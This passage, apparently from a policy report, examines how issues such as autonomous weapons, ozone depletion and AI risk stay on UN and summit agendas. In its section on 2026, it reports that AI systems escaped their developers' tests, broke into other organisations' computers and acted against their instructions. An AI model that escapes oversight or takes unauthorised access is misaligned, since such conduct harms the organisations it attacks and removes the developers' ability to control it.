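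At the conference that November, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November before governments settled on the word "elaborate" instead. The group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be legally binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), but the United States preferred voluntary rules.

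### What consensus did to the pace and to the talks' survival

The consensus rule slowed the talks. By 2026 most participating parties wanted a binding agreement, and under majority voting they could have started to negotiate one.

Governments have got round the same problem before by negotiating outside the convention. In 1996 its parties could agree only on limited restrictions on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately. They signed a ban on anti-personnel mines about fourteen months later, in December 1997. Norway did the same with cluster munitions, holding the first conference in February 2007, and governments adopted a treaty in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, so a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out some of the countries most likely to build them.

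Consensus may also have helped the talks survive, because a government that cannot be outvoted has little to fear from another year of discussion. Russia had a further reason to keep the talks in Geneva. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia against, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. If the Geneva talks had lapsed, the subject would probably have moved to the Assembly, where other governments could outvote Russia. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that taking the subject to other forums would be counterproductive.

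This explanation fits Russia's behaviour, but so does a simpler one. Renewing a small expert group costs very little, and diplomats rarely want the blame for ending talks that most countries support. Either way, the experts met in most years and advanced by small changes in wording, without the long silence and sudden large agreement that Baumgartner and Jones would predict. Friction limited what the experts agreed on much more than how often they met.

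### Ozone: a treaty that governments can tighten

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, but it set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists published measurements of a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to hold CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998.

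These cuts were too small to stop the damage. But the negotiators had included a procedure for making them stricter, called an adjustment:

1. At least every four years, the parties review the limits, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs.
2. A party that wants tighter limits sends in a proposal, which the treaty's secretariat circulates at least six months before the next meeting.
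3. The parties, who meet every year, try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The new limits bind every party six months after the UN formally notifies them. No parliament has to ratify anything.

The 1992 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol shows how quickly this can work. In 1990 the parties had agreed in London to end CFC consumption by 2000. The scientific panel's next report, completed in late 1991, found that ozone was thinning over Europe and North America in spring and summer as well as in winter, which meant more ultraviolet light when people are outdoors. In February 1992 the United States said it would stop making CFCs by the end of 1995. In Copenhagen that November, the parties agreed on a 75 per cent cut from January 1994 and a complete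 phase-out from January 1996. These limits became binding on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

Suppose an industrialised country consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986. The table shows how much it could consume in each year under the three schedules. The 1998 figure in the first column combines half a year at 80 per cent with half a year at 50 per cent.

| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
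|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 1996 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| **Total (tonnes)** | **355,000** | **145,000** | **25,000** |

In five years, the country's total allowance fell by 93 per cent from the original schedule, apart from small exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The governments did not have to write or ratify a new treaty for this.

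An adjustment can only tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding chemicals requires an amendment, which applies only to countries that ratify it. The Copenhagen meeting also adopted an amendment that covered several more chemicals. It took effect in June 1994, nearly nine months after the adjustment. The Pandemic Agreement must go through the same slow ratification process.

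The parties used the adjustment procedure six times between 1990 and 2007 and never needed a vote. But unlike the delegates in Geneva, each party knew that a large majority could outvote it.

### What brought the parties back

By the 2000s industrialised countries had almost stopped using CFCs, and the ozone layer seldom made the news. In 2007, without any dramatic event to prompt them, the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, by about ten years. HCFCs also warm the climate, so governments that cared about climate change had a new reason to act. Downs would have expected a faded problem to regain attention through its link to a newer one.

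Measurements also revived interest. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced about half the increase to eastern China. The parties discussed the increase at their next annual meeting, China acted against illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

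Ministers would not normally have heard about an unexplained rise in a little-known gas. They heard about this one because scientists were still measuring the gas and the parties were already due to meet that year.

Part of the system still depends on regular political decisions. Developing countries received an extra ten years to meet the CFC limits, and since the early 1990s a fund has helped them pay for the change. Donor governments must agree on new money for the fund every three years, so a loss of interest could still do harm.

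### The climate panel: assessments without limits

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, also publishes scientific assessments in cycles, and completed six between 1990 and 2023. The first gave governments a common starting point for negotiating the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and the later ones brought climate change back to the attention of ministers and newspapers every five to eight years.

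The IPCC's reports, unlike those of the ozone panels, do not lead to a decision. Governments have no procedure for tightening a shared limit on emissions after each report, and under the Paris Agreement every country sets its own target. The panel also needs its member governments' consent to proceed, and in 2024 and 2025 they repeatedly failed to agree on when to publish the main reports of the seventh round. So the panel has done well at keeping attention on climate change but has had much less effect on emissions.

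### Why ozone is a favourable case

The ozone treaty had several advantages that are rare in dealing with other technological risks, and they may explain as much of its success as its procedures do.

Governments had only a small number of CFC producers to persuade or police. The largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world's output. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which gave them a strong reason to join, and all 193 UN members now have.

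Substitutes for CFCs were available or within reach. Manufacturers of spray cans could switch to other gases cheaply, and many American ones had done so in the 1970s. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont had stopped most of its research on alternatives around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986, when limits began to look likely. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped produce the substitutes that helped make it possible. Once the large companies had substitutes to sell, a ban created a market for them.

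People could also give up CFCs without noticing much, since the main change was a different liquid inside the refrigerator. They therefore had little reason to feel the discouragement that Downs described. The harm built up slowly, but the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole gave the subject one dramatic moment just as governments were negotiating.

Cyber operations and autonomous weapons have few of these features. Many governments want these capabilities for themselves and see no substitute for them. Malicious software is cheap and easy to copy, so there is no short list of producers. Secret hacking cannot be measured the way a laboratory detects a banned gas in an air sample. A procedure for tightening limits would help little if governments could not agree on a first limit or check compliance with it.

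### The 1988 item: reports but no talks

In December 1988 the General Assembly adopted a resolution from India on how scientific and technological developments affect international security. The subject is still on the Assembly's agenda, which it joined ten years before cyber security did. For much of that time India kept it there with resolutions that many Western governments opposed, partly because the texts also criticised controls on technology exports.

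In 2017 India proposed a narrower resolution asking the Secretary-General to report on current developments in science and technology, and he published a report each year from 2018 to 2025. Recent reports covered AI, quantum computers that could break common forms of encryption, and 3D printers that can make firearms. It is unclear whether many delegates read them.

Governments have never set up an expert group or working group under this item. Security Council Report finds that no body does for technology in general what the Assembly's talks have done for cyber security. As a result, Security Council members have no single source of analysis on how new technologies may affect peace.

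Both Assembly items began with a place on the agenda and a request for reports. The Security Council's experience with small arms showed that these do little unless someone uses them. The cyber item gained an expert group in its sixth year. One major power backed it throughout, and a second later competed for control of it. India persisted with the 1988 item, but there was no body for specialists to attend.

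Its subject may also be too broad. A foreign ministry can send a cyber specialist to talks on cyber security, but it has no obvious person to send to talks on everything scientists might invent. Governments that became worried about a particular technology asked for separate talks on it, as they did for autonomous weapons. The general item may have helped some governments notice the danger earlier, but that would be difficult to prove.

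### Standing and renewable mandates

| Subject | What continues without a new decision | What governments had to renew | Who could block a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Since 2026, the Global Mechanism | The Assembly item; expert and working groups | A majority of the Assembly |
| Autonomous weapons | No talks on the subject | The expert meetings and group | Any one of the 128 parties |
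| Ozone | Yearly meetings and regular assessments | The fund for developing countries | Any donor could withhold money |
| Science and technology | Nothing | The Assembly item and the reports | A majority of the Assembly |

The voting rule in the last column matters more than whether a mandate has an end date. A simple majority can keep an item on the Assembly's agenda, so in practice the cyber item was nearly as safe as a standing mandate. The weapons group was much less safe, because a single objection would have ended it.

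The cyber working group's mandate ended in July 2025 and the weapons group's in 2026, when relations among the major powers were very poor. The cyber talks nevertheless became permanent, and the weapons group's task changed from listing elements to drafting an agreement, although on the friction account both were in danger of lapsing or coming back weaker. In both cases, the deadline seems to have pushed governments into decisions they had put off for years, as Kingdon would expect. Friction still had a large effect on the texts, which were weaker than most governments wanted.

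Two cases do not settle the matter, especially since people are more likely to remember the groups that succeeded. Deadlines do not always produce agreement. An Assembly working group on threats to satellites and other objects in space reached the end of its mandate in 2023 without agreeing on a report. The Assembly later set up a successor, again because it could do so by vote.

A permanent forum avoids the risk of lapsing but loses the pressure of a deadline. The ozone treaty makes up for this with scientific assessments at least every four years, a yearly meeting where the parties can act on them, and a vote if they cannot all agree. The Global Mechanism on cyber security has a yearly meeting but no regular scientific assessment and no vote. Its first real deadline will be the review conference at the end of its five-year cycle, around 2030.

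## How has AI risk moved through multilateral agendas since 2023?

AI has spread through international meetings much faster than cyber security, which took 27 years to get a permanent forum. In September 2026 AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Debate, the yearly round of national statements at the UN General Assembly. Four years earlier only five speakers mentioned it, according to UN figures in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). (The center is a research institute at New York University.)

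Governments' interest in AI's dangers has been less steady than their interest in AI itself. They paid a lot of attention to the dangers in 2023, shifted towards investment and access in 2025, and returned to the dangers in the summer of 2026, after AI systems escaped from their developers' tests and broke into other organisations' computers.

### What the counts miss

The share of speeches that mentioned AI rose from about 3 per cent in the 2022 debate to 66 per cent. Part of that rise comes from the choice of starting year, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after that debate, and most ministers had not yet tried a chatbot.

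The count also gives every mention equal weight. A president who spent half a speech on the danger of losing control of AI would count once, as would one who added a sentence about wanting more data centres. The total could rise even if concern about AI's dangers were falling.

The usual measure of the Security Council's attention to a theme is the number of meetings it holds on it. The Council held 23 meetings on technology from 2016 to 2025, most of them on cyber threats or technology more broadly. Nearly two-thirds were informal, which leaves eight or nine formal ones. Security Council Report describes five meetings on AI, three of them formal.

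These figures leave out meetings that were officially on other topics. In September 2024 the Council met on Lebanon after communication devices exploded across the country, and several members discussed the attack as a cyber operation. Russia, which usually wants cyber security left to the General Assembly, suggested that Lebanon use the UN's directory of cyber contacts. Global Issues reported that in September 2026 members argued over wording on new technology in a presidential statement on terrorism. The next month, drones and cyberattacks came up in a debate on shipping.

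Some Council discussions take place outside formal meetings. In March 2020, members privately discussed a cyberattack on Georgia under "any other business", and Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States then blamed Russia in front of reporters. Counts of thematic meetings therefore understate how often the Council discusses technology, and they don't show whether those discussions had any result.

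### The Council's meetings on AI

| Date | Convened by | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Formal briefing | Opportunities and risks |
| December 2023 | Albania, United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula meeting | Hate speech and disinformation |
| December 2024 | United States | Formal briefing | AI in general |
| April 2025 | Greece, France, South Korea | Arria-formula meeting | Safe and inclusive AI |
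| September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | AI in general |
| 2 September 2026 | Held under France's presidency | Informal interactive dialogue | Uses in preventing and ending conflict |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Formal briefing | Safety of the most advanced AI |
| 24 November 2026 | Held under Latvia's presidency | Formal meeting | AI, drones and the resolution of conflicts |

In July 2023, Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. The briefers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating a new UN body for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

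The UN Security Council adopted nothing at its July 2023 meeting on AI. Britain held a summit on AI safety that November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the expert advisory group he had promised at the Council meeting, and its report led in stages to the General Assembly's new scientific panel on AI.

The Council held its next formal meeting on AI seventeen months later, in December 2024. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, convened it, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired. But the Biden administration had a month left in office, and the theme lost its most powerful sponsor under the next administration, which took a very different view of international rules.

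In September 2025, South Korea's President Lee Jae Myung chaired the UN Security Council's first open debate on AI, at which countries outside the Council could ask to speak. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Guterres named four priorities: human control over the use of force, common regulation, protection against fabricated information, and help for countries that lack AI.

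Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the Council that some AIs could surpass most people at most mental tasks in as little as five years. He said that researchers still did not know how to make them follow instructions reliably, and that in the extreme case humans could permanently lose control of them. The Council had therefore heard about loss of control a year before France made it the subject of a meeting, but as one danger among several.

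In early September 2026, under France's presidency, members held a closed dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes this topic as an easier starting point than military AI, because the permanent members are developing military systems that they do not want others to regulate.

France held its second meeting in response to the summer's security incidents. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot (2026), explained that AI models had acted outside the limits set by their developers and that France judged the danger serious enough for the Council. The meeting took place on 23 September, about ten weeks after the best-known incident and during the week when national leaders come to New York.

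This looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows. Experts had warned about such behaviour for years, then the incidents occurred while France, which cared about the subject, happened to hold the presidency. If the incidents had occurred a few months later, France would no longer have held it, though other members might have acted.

The UN Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bengio spoke again, this time as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been hit by one of the break-ins.

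Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the views of three AI company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of what their AI agents do. He also warned against frightening stories about AI, and thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

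All four wanted better international reporting of AI incidents. But Bengio did not accept that the companies were trapped in a race, and told the Council they could slow down if they chose. He also acknowledged a common suspicion that the companies' warnings are marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

Altman and Amodei asked for international safeguards that their own government opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). Accounts of the meeting mention no agreed text. Barrot called the meeting the first step in a long but "irreversible" effort to regulate AI, though France's Council presidency ended a week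 later.

The follow-up was quicker than after the earlier meetings. On 18 November an informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time. Security Council Report had recommended a group of this kind in March. The Council returned to AI on 24 November, under Latvia's presidency. Global Issues describes a wider discussion than before, covering drones, disinformation, AI that helps choose targets, and how peacemaking can keep up with them. Guterres told members that they had "a special duty" to stop competition over technology from undermining peace.

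The Center on International Cooperation argues that meetings like these matter even without decisions, because governments that keep repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control" contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. That may happen eventually, but customary law depends on what states do as well as what they say, and several of the participating governments are building weapons that need less and less human control.

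### The one agreed text, and what one member removed

By March 2026 the Security Council had adopted only one text on technology as a theme, the presidential statement of 21 October 2024, which does not mention AI (UN Security Council, *Statement by the President of the Security Council*, 2024). Switzerland wrote it during its presidency for a meeting on scientific developments that paid particular attention to devices that connect to the human brain.

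Security Council Report's *Briefing on “Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security”* (2024) describes the negotiations over a draft that Switzerland circulated on 4 October. Members met once and then continued by email under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless a member objects before a deadline. Objections blocked the text three times before a revised draft passed.

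The first draft had invited the Secretary-General to do three things:

1. Take scientific advances into account when the UN analyses conflicts and plans missions.
2. Brief the Council on the subject every year.
3. Cover it in his reports on the countries already on the Council's agenda.

One member had the whole paragraph removed. References to human rights law, the laws of war and the ethical use of science were also cut at one member's request. Security Council Report doesn't name the member in either case. Russia made a similar complaint at the meeting, arguing that the Council should not intrude on the work of the Assembly's peacekeeping committee, but this doesn't prove that Russia had the paragraph removed.

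The final text commits the Council to take account of scientific advances "more systematically, where appropriate, and in line with its mandate", but does not require anyone to report by a set date. A yearly briefing would have put technology back on the Council's agenda in 2025 and 2026 whichever country held the presidency, much as the October debate does for women, peace and security.

Germany won agreement on a similar reporting request for climate change in 2011. By 2024, members found it harder to agree on almost everything, so the difference may reflect the state of the Council more than any special fear of technology. Still, earlier efforts on technology had also failed. Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cyber security in 2021 but dropped it, partly because members worried that it would interfere with the Assembly's cyber talks. In September 2024, governments deleted a passage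 on the misuse of digital technology, including AI, from the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on reforming the UN.

Several members asked for the October statement to include wording on sharing technology and training people in poorer countries, and the final text has a long paragraph on both.

### The summits: from safety to action to impact, and back

The summits on AI began outside the UN, with the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted for governments and companies at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also supported a scientific report on the risks, which Bengio agreed to lead.

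Safety was still the main subject six months later at the Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted. Sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. But the organisers added innovation and inclusion to the programme and dropped "safety" from the title.

France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. US Vice-President JD Vance told the audience that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain said the text offered too little on global governance and national security. Later that week Britain renamed its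 AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. Safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes, and most of the others concerned growth, skills and access. More than eighty countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the voluntary declaration, which was probably easier to sign because it committed them to so little.

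| Summit | Date | Title | Months since the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | n/a |
| Seoul | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 6 |
| Paris | February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 9 |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 12 |
| Geneva | Planned for 2027 | To be decided by Switzerland | At least 11 |

The summits' titles make the change in agenda look more complete than it was. Bengio's scientific report appeared before the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits, whatever topics the hosts had chosen. Like the ozone panels' assessments, the reports kept coming after politicians had turned to other subjects, but nobody at the summits had to act on them.

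Baumgartner and Jones would expect an issue to change as new participants join. Each host of the AI summits brought its own priorities, and the number of governments that endorsed the outcome roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Many of the newcomers had no companies building advanced AI and were more concerned about missing AI's benefits. The summits held governments' attention for more than two years partly because successive hosts changed the focus.

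Concern for safety returned in 2026 through the Council and national governments, before Switzerland held its summit. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the Council in September that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), proposes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

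The G20 includes all five permanent members of the Security Council, plus Brazil, India and South Korea. It normally acts by consensus, so Britain will need American consent for a joint text or will have to settle for a declaration by willing countries. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, but South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit and convened the Security Council's 2025 debate, is due to take over the presidency in 2028. The proposal therefore has a better chance of support from the next presidency than most summit promises have had.

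### The Assembly's Panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had agreed to both in principle a year earlier, in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact of the Future.

The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their main task is to write a yearly report that summarises the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without telling governments what policies to adopt. They can also publish shorter briefs on specific topics. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Panel's first report was due in time for the first Dialogue in July, so the experts had about five months to prepare it.

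The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions alongside existing UN events, in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027, which saves money because many delegates will already be there. The agenda includes safety, human rights and the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. Two co-chairs summarise the discussion. Governments do not have to negotiate the summary, so it is easy to produce but can also be easily ignored.

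Almost immediately, the Panel used its power to publish briefs. As the Assembly's new session opened in September, it released one on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the risk that they act against their instructions. The brief covered an incident barely two months old, and Bengio spoke to the Security Council soon afterwards. An assessment body that published only once a year would have missed this opportunity.

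The Panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI, so governments discuss military AI elsewhere. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, and a second, a year later, called for a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports that this was the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices, and that the United States did not attend. Excluding military AI may have made the Panel acceptable to governments that would never let outside experts examine their weapons. But treating the two separately is a poor fit for the 2026 incidents, because a civilian AI agent that breaks into computers raises much the same questions as a military one.

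### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The most concrete step on AI incidents in 2026 came outside the UN, when the United States and China agreed during President Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington to set up a channel for communicating about them. They also confirmed a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

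*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes each government's announcement of the agreement. The White House version uses "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI". The two announcements otherwise match closely, but neither defines an incident or sets a time limit for one government to notify the other.

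*U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a possible alert system on 21 September, before the Council met, and said he wanted more openness between the world's top two AI powers. The Council meeting therefore cannot have produced the idea, although it came two days before the White House announcement. The same incidents probably encouraged both the meeting and the proposal.

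This fits Lundgren and Klamberg's explanation of why the United States keeps some matters away from the Council. Through the channel, the United States could reach the government whose AI programme worried it most without giving other countries a say. Those countries might benefit if the channel prevents a crisis, but they have no right to know what is discussed there. By comparison, the UN's directory of cyber contacts covers most member states.

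### Where governments stand

**The United States**, whose consent matters most, accepts talks about AI but opposes anything that looks like international control. Kratsios told the Council in September 2026 that discussion there "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and instead offered American technology to allies and partners. This position is recent. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI in general, which called for safe and trustworthy systems and passed without a vote. Since then, the United States has voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

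China wants the UN to lead on AI and to give development and security equal weight. In July 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, which passed without a vote, and a year later it proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. China gains from these positions because, although it has only one of the Assembly's 193 votes, it lends to and trades with many of the other members. It has been less keen on the Security Council taking up technical subjects. At a meeting on ransomware attacks against hospitals, it suggested that more specialised bodies would be better suited to the issue.

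**Russia** doubts that the Council should discuss AI as a theme. At South Korea's debate in 2025, its representative questioned how such a broad subject related to the Council's mandate. In September 2026, according to Xinhua, Russia agreed that humans must control AI but said that each state should decide how, and that international talks should be among governments and work by consensus. Russia has made the same points about cyber security and autonomous weapons. These positions leave it free to join any discussion and block any rule it dislikes. But Russia accepted the 2024 presidential statement, so its objection to technology as a theme is not absolute.

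France makes the strongest case for the Council to address AI. It argued in September 2026 that advanced AI spreads expertise that can serve cyber, chemical or biological attacks, which the Council already deals with. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and wanted governments to write common rules under the UN. Nineteen months earlier, France had hosted the summit that moved the discussion away from safety. Its priorities seem to have changed with events, as most governments' did.

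**Brazil** has not wanted the UN Security Council to take the lead. As an elected member in July 2023, it warned against viewing AI mainly as a security problem when most uses were civilian, and preferred the General Assembly for long-term work because every country sits there. It took a similar position on cyber security, worrying that another forum would stretch small delegations and make agreement harder, but accepted that the Council might need to respond to a particular cyber incident that threatened peace. In July 2025, under Brazil's presidency, the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes China, Russia and India, issued a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance.

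Governments asking for access to AI probably form the largest group. For many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, the immediate danger is that their hospitals, schools and armies will come to depend on technology owned by a few foreign companies. Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist, told the Council in 2025 that leading AI models worked less well in many languages other than English, and asked for smaller models that need less data and computing power. These governments tend to support the Panel and the Dialogue, where each has a seat and capacity-building is part of the mandate.

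Their demands do not conflict in principle with concern about safety, since a country can want both cheap AI and protection from dangerous AI. Delangue linked the two at the Council, arguing that countries without good AI may be unable to defend themselves against attackers who have it. But linking access to safety makes agreement harder. Governments that want access have little reason to accept limits on powerful AI without something in return, and the companies and countries that own the technology have so far offered voluntary sharing on their own terms. Governments have still not settled a similar exchange, of virus samples for vaccines, in the annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

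## What are the costs of keeping an issue on the agenda?

In three years AI has gained a UN scientific panel, a yearly UN dialogue, an expert group at the Security Council and a series of summits. Each takes money and diplomats' time, and critics think permanent attention also does other harm. Attention may become routine, scatter expertise across too many forums, or give the Security Council too much influence. The public may wrongly assume that someone is dealing with the problem, or stop listening to warnings that don't come true. The evidence is much better for some of these objections than for others.

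### Unread reports and repeated resolutions

As part of the UN80 reforms, Secretary-General António Guterres had his staff examine the instructions, or mandates, that governments give the UN. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) gives these figures, mostly for 2024:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Meetings the UN supported | 27,000 |
| Reports the Secretariat published | More than 1,100 |
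| Average length of reports to the main UN bodies | About 11,300 words |
| Direct cost of meetings and documents | More than $360 million |
| Reports with fewer than 2,000 downloads | Nearly 65 per cent |
| Assembly agenda items that come up every year | 215 |
| Yearly items that led to no resolution or decision | About one in five |
| Assembly resolutions on recurring subjects that nearly repeat the previous text (since 2010) | More than half |
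| Active mandates with no instructions on review or ending | More than 85 per cent |

The UN supported over 100 meetings per working day that year. If all its reports were of average length, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 100 eight-hour days to read them. Nobody has to read them all, but governments clearly ask for more than most can follow. The burden is heaviest on small countries. The Solomon Islands' representative, speaking for the Pacific islands, said that every extra report, negotiation and overlapping mandate had a significant impact on a small delegation, according to UN India's *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Pacific governments are also among those that most want the UN to keep discussing climate change, so they have reasons both to add meetings and to cut them.

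The download figures are weaker evidence of whether reports keep a subject on the agenda, because they don't show who downloaded each report. A report downloaded only by one diplomat from each of the 193 member states would rank near the bottom of the list, yet it would have reached every government. The review, written by UN officials, acknowledges that download figures alone do not prove a report useless.

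A report can also bring governments back to a subject even if few of them read all of it, as the October debates on women, peace and security show. But a short report would do this as well as a long one, so low readership is a good reason to cut the word limits, as Guterres suggests, and a weaker reason to stop asking for reports.

Repetition is also hard to judge from the counts. A resolution that nearly copies the last one may be an empty ritual, or it may keep a subject on the agenda until governments want to do more. The Assembly's item on cyber security produced little for five years and then led to expert talks, while its 1988 item on science and technology never led to such talks. In their early years, the two items would probably have looked much alike on all these measures.

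When the UN drops a report, it can lose expertise as well as information. *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026), by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), estimates that a plan to have fewer independent human rights experts report to the Assembly each year would remove about 9 to 15 reports over three sessions. The Assembly never formally adopted the plan, but governments have begun making reductions, and experts who lose a report also lose part of their regular UN funding. ISHR also fears that their subjects will become less visible in New York. It campaigns for these experts, so it has reason to stress the harm, but reports do bring funding and staff time, and a theme that loses its report may also lose the people who know about it.

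### The 2026 attempt to clear the backlog

UN members have tried to streamline mandates since at least 1954. The last big attempt, in 2006, reviewed them one by one and largely failed, and the problems have since grown worse. This supports the view that mandates last partly because they are hard to end. But governments do close UN bodies. Over roughly the past decade they closed more than 50 and created more than 60, leaving over 240.

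On 31 March 2026 the Assembly voted 168 to 4, with Russia against, to try again. Under the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), governments are to include a review clause in every new or renewed mandate, with reviews preferably every three to five years. They will also consider moving subjects now taken up every year to every two years, and those taken up every two years to every three.

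Guterres suggested that new resolutions include expiry dates. Governments agreed to include them only "as appropriate", and said that a mandate continues until the UN has carried it out, it reaches its own end date, or they decide otherwise. A review therefore gives opponents a chance to end a mandate, but they still have to persuade other governments. This is a reasonable compromise between a mandate that nobody examines and one that expires automatically.

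The Assembly exempted some mandates from its review of old ones, including those that create institutions, set universal norms or concern current political situations that affect peace. The exemption does not cover its separate plans to combine reports and discuss subjects less often. A permanent forum could therefore survive the review but receive fewer reports or be debated less often. Longer gaps between reports or debates might do little harm for the ozone layer, but a technology can change a great deal in two years.

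### Several forums on one subject

Russia told the Security Council in June 2024 that spreading cyber security discussions across several UN platforms could "nullify" what the General Assembly had achieved over decades. In the same debate, according to Security Council Report, Egypt said the Council should not set rules on matters that require an open process. Brazil objected to the strain on small delegations.

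The second part of the argument is that overlap gives governments power to choose where an issue is heard. When several institutions deal with one subject and none has authority over the others, a government can take its case to whichever is most likely to support it, a practice scholars call forum shopping. Russia did something like this too, with its rival cyber working group in 2018. Its complaint about duplication is partly an objection to the forums it likes least, and the same is probably true of most governments that complain about duplication.

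The argument for overlapping forums is that one may make progress when the other stalls. Suppose two forums each have a 50 per cent chance of making no progress in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 25 per cent. If the same dispute between governments would block both, the chance stays at 50 per cent and the second forum adds only expense.

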